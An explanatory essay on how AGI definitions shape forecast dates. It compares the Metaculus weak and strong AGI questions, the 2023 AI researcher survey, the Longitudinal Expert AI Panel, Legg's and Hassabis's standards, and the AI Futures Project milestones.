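Many people who quote a date for AGI take it from Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts. It has two main questions about AGI. Anthony (2020) opened the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. An early wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets four tests that a typical college-educated person could pass. The harder question, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies for a betting market, sets four tests that at least some people could pass.

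| Weakly general system | General system |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test what a pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject of a large question set, and 90% on average |
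| Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware |

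The consistency rule doesn't strictly order these two questions. A system could build the Ferrari and still get lost in *Montezuma's Revenge*, passing the harder set of tests but failing the easier one. Few people would expect this, but a "weak" definition is guaranteed to be met first only if the strong one includes all of its requirements.

Both questions require "a single unified software system" that isn't simply "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" specialised to the tests, which excludes a toolset. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that AI had reportedly met three of the four weak tests. GPT-3 had passed the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 the Turing test, leaving only the Atari game. A toolset made of those three models would need just one more tool, but the unified clause requires one system to pass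 all four tests.

This gap is probably smaller than it looks, because later models can usually do what earlier ones did, and people have little reason to test new models on old exams. The detailed conditions may be a bigger obstacle. The early wording of the SAT test allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the internet has very likely been trained on more than that. Such a model could be disqualified regardless of its score.

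A definition's specific requirements can affect forecasts. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened when the Metaculus forecast for the easier question was October 18, 2025. One trader bet against it, citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. By the end of October 2025, the Metaculus forecast had moved back about two years, to October 17, 2027. Language models had improved a great deal in the meantime, so the specific tests seem to explain the delay better than disappointment with AI does.

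### Can anyone tell whether a system is unified?

The clause tests how the system behaves and also sets a condition on how people built it. A system might show that it is unified by explaining its reasoning on an exam problem, or by reporting its progress and naming objects while it plays the game.

These demonstrations would rule out a crude bundle of programs but not a slightly better one. A language model that wasn't playing the game could still describe the play accurately by reading the log of a separate game-playing program. It could announce, for example, that it had found the key and was heading for the next room.

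The condition on construction is hard to check, since outsiders usually can't see how a company's system is built. It also lets in a system that it seems meant to exclude. Suppose a company takes one language model and trains it further on pronoun puzzles, SAT problems and *Montezuma's Revenge*. One set of parameters now handles all three, so there are no sub-systems, but the result might be nearly as narrow as a separate program for each test. By contrast, a broad model that uses a calculator and a search engine has separate parts, though neither tool is specialised to the tests.

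The most useful part of the clause is its closing requirement for a single system "applicable to many problems". Testers could freeze a system once it had passed all four tests, then give it an unfamiliar game and a chemistry exam. A bundle built for the original tests would fail. A self-coordinating collection that could handle new tasks would pass, and it would be hard to call it specialised. On this reading, the clause is mostly about breadth and has little to do with the number of parts.

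A public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers can settle the easier question, but if there is a dispute, the question's author picks two AI experts and the three of them vote. A similar committee can settle the harder question directly. Forecasts of these dates therefore depend partly on how forecasters expect three people to interpret the word "unified".

### Dates that moved while the tests stayed the same

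In 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was September 3, 2027 for the easier question and November 8, 2030 for the harder one. The median is the date by which forecasters collectively see a 50% chance that the question's criteria will be met.

| | Median in late October 2025 | Median in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general system | October 17, 2027 | September 3, 2027 |
| General system | June 2033 | November 8, 2030 |
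| Gap between them | About 5 years 8 months | About 3 years 2 months |

The forecast date for the easier definition moved by about six weeks, and the date for the harder one moved by more than two and a half years. The definitions hardly changed between the two readings, so most of the movement must come from changes in people's views of progress or in who was forecasting.

The middle half of the 2026 forecast for the harder question runs from March 2028 to October 2036, a range of more than eight years. That spread within a single definition is well over twice the gap between the forecast dates for the two definitions. For someone who wants to know when an AI will be able to build a Ferrari, the pace of robotics is a much larger source of uncertainty than the meaning of the question.

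### Every task in 2047, every occupation in 2116

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, a change in the question's wording moved the combined forecast by 69 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about all occupations being fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

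Both versions included an instruction to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them. Both also allowed many different machines, so the choice between one system and a collection can't explain the 69-year gap.

If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one large task, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the forecast date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The combined answers are very inconsistent, because they put the date for occupations two generations later.

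Grace and colleagues did not know the reason, but they discussed several possibilities. Respondents may have seen occupations as more than the tasks that make them up. The questions about tasks also included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while the questions about occupations did not. And respondents considered particular occupations, such as surgeon, before the question about all occupations, which may have made it harder to imagine machines that can do everything.

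That last explanation seems plausible, because people can easily agree that machines will do "every task" without thinking of any specific task. The figures were also unstable. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060 and 2164, so one date moved by 13 years and the other by 48.

*The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (Wesney, 2026) cites this gap, which it puts at more than seventy years, to argue that most debates about AGI timelines are about definitions and not technology. But the two definitions are nearly equivalent, so the gap in the survey mainly shows how easily the framing of a question can change a forecast date decades away. It doesn't show that researchers who give different dates have different definitions.

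The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers more recent forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. The panel answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026. According to Lee, AGI in this survey must outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median forecast for AGI was 2050. A collection of systems could meet this definition, since the requirements concern results and cost.

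The panel's forecast can't be compared directly with the 2023 survey's. The panel's definition leaves out physical work and a tenth of the remaining tasks, and it permits machines that cost more than people, all of which should make the date earlier. The two forecasts also differ in their human standard and mix of respondents.

### Legg and Hassabis

Shane Legg uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. The comparison is with ordinary people, and physical work doesn't count. In November 2026, Digg reported that Legg had provisionally put the chance of minimal AGI arriving before 2028 at 65%.

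A plain toolset would not qualify, because it is not an agent. A collection of systems with a good dispatcher probably would, at least if Legg still holds the view behind his 2007 formula, which places no limits on an agent's internal workings. The collection would also have to do ordinary things, such as remembering what a colleague said a few days earlier.

Demis Hassabis's definition of AGI requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those of exceptional people. He has proposed testing whether a system that had learned only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. According to Todd, Hassabis said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years. By October, The Free Press Journal reported that he expected it within two to three years.

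Hassabis requires that a general system's design be able, in principle, to learn anything computable. This excludes a fixed set of specialists, but it is less clear whether it excludes a team of agents. Einstein had help from Marcel Grossmann with the mathematics of general relativity, so it would be odd to fail a machine solely because two of its parts had worked on the equations together.

Hassabis's date is later than Legg's, as one would expect from his stricter standard, since a system with the full range of human abilities could also do what people typically do. But Legg may also be more optimistic, and only forecasts from both men for the same standard could separate the two explanations. Hassabis's change from five years to two or three is easier to interpret, because he doesn't seem to have lowered his standard over those months.

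### Milestones instead of AGI

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, mostly avoids the word AGI and forecasts separate milestones instead. Several of them depend on a choice a company would make. For example, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) count an AI as an Automated Coder once the leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

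Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define the next milestone, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), in a similar way. It is reached when a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and could therefore automate all white-collar work.

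A company that fired its researchers would care whether the research got done, not how many programs did it. A self-coordinating collection of programs could therefore be an SAR, but a set of tools that needed people to choose experiments and carry results between programs could not, because the company would have to keep those people. The same applies to TED-AI, since managing a project is white-collar work.

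All the forecasters behind the November 2026 update expect an SAR to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the same milestones but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, so he disagrees with them only about how fast AI will progress.

The group changed its mind after the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Before that, Eli Lifland's median for an SAR had been about 2030. Lifland and colleagues calculate that help from AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

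Even with the definition fixed, their methods give dates for an SAR that differ by more than a year. Their main model, when they require it to match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending AI company employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.

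Todd estimated about a 25% chance that AI able to automate AI research would arrive before 2029. That forecast dates from early 2026, before METR's estimate, so newer evidence may explain part of the difference between it and the November update.

### Strict standards with early dates

A strict definition often goes with an early date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic's March 2025 forecast that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The expert panel's standard, the top 10% of experts, seems lower, but the panel's median forecast is more than twenty years later.

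Anthropic's forecasters evidently expected much faster progress than the panel did. The definitions also differ in other ways, and a system might match Nobel laureates in biology and mathematics while being unable to do 90% of office tasks at an acceptable price. But these differences seem unlikely to account for the two decades between the forecasts.

Recent experience favours the faster view. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, particularly since the panel answered before the autumn's releases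 and measurements. It is weaker evidence about any exact date, because someone who forecasts 18 months accurately can still misjudge a milestone that depends on abilities nobody has yet measured.

### How much of a gap is due to the definition

To find out how much of a difference in dates comes from definitions, one has to put both definitions to both forecasters. Suppose that Ana expects fast progress and Ben expects slow progress, and that they give these median dates:

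| | All computer work | All physical work too |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2028 | 2030 |
| Ben | 2038 | 2060 |

If Ana is asked about computer work and Ben about all work, their forecasts are 32 years apart. Asking Ana about all work instead narrows the gap by only two years, which suggests that nearly all of it comes from their different views of progress. Asking Ben about computer work instead narrows it by 22 years, which suggests that most of it comes from the definition. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because Ben expects 22 years between the two milestones while Ana expects only two.

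This helps explain why the AI Futures Project's milestones are so close together. The group expects an SAR to speed up the research that leads to TED-AI, so the second might soon follow the first even if it is much more capable. The gap between Metaculus's two medians also shrank as the median for the harder definition moved earlier. People who expect slow progress have more reason to argue about which tasks belong in the definition.

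The number of systems appears to affect the forecast date less than the tasks do. Metaculus explicitly excludes bundles of specialists, but the researcher survey, the expert panel and the AI Futures Project's milestones all allow a collection of systems, and their dates range from 2027 to 2116. To measure the effect directly, a survey could ask the same people for both a toolset date and a single-system date, with the tasks, human standard and cost unchanged. Consistent answers would put the toolset date no later than the single-system date.
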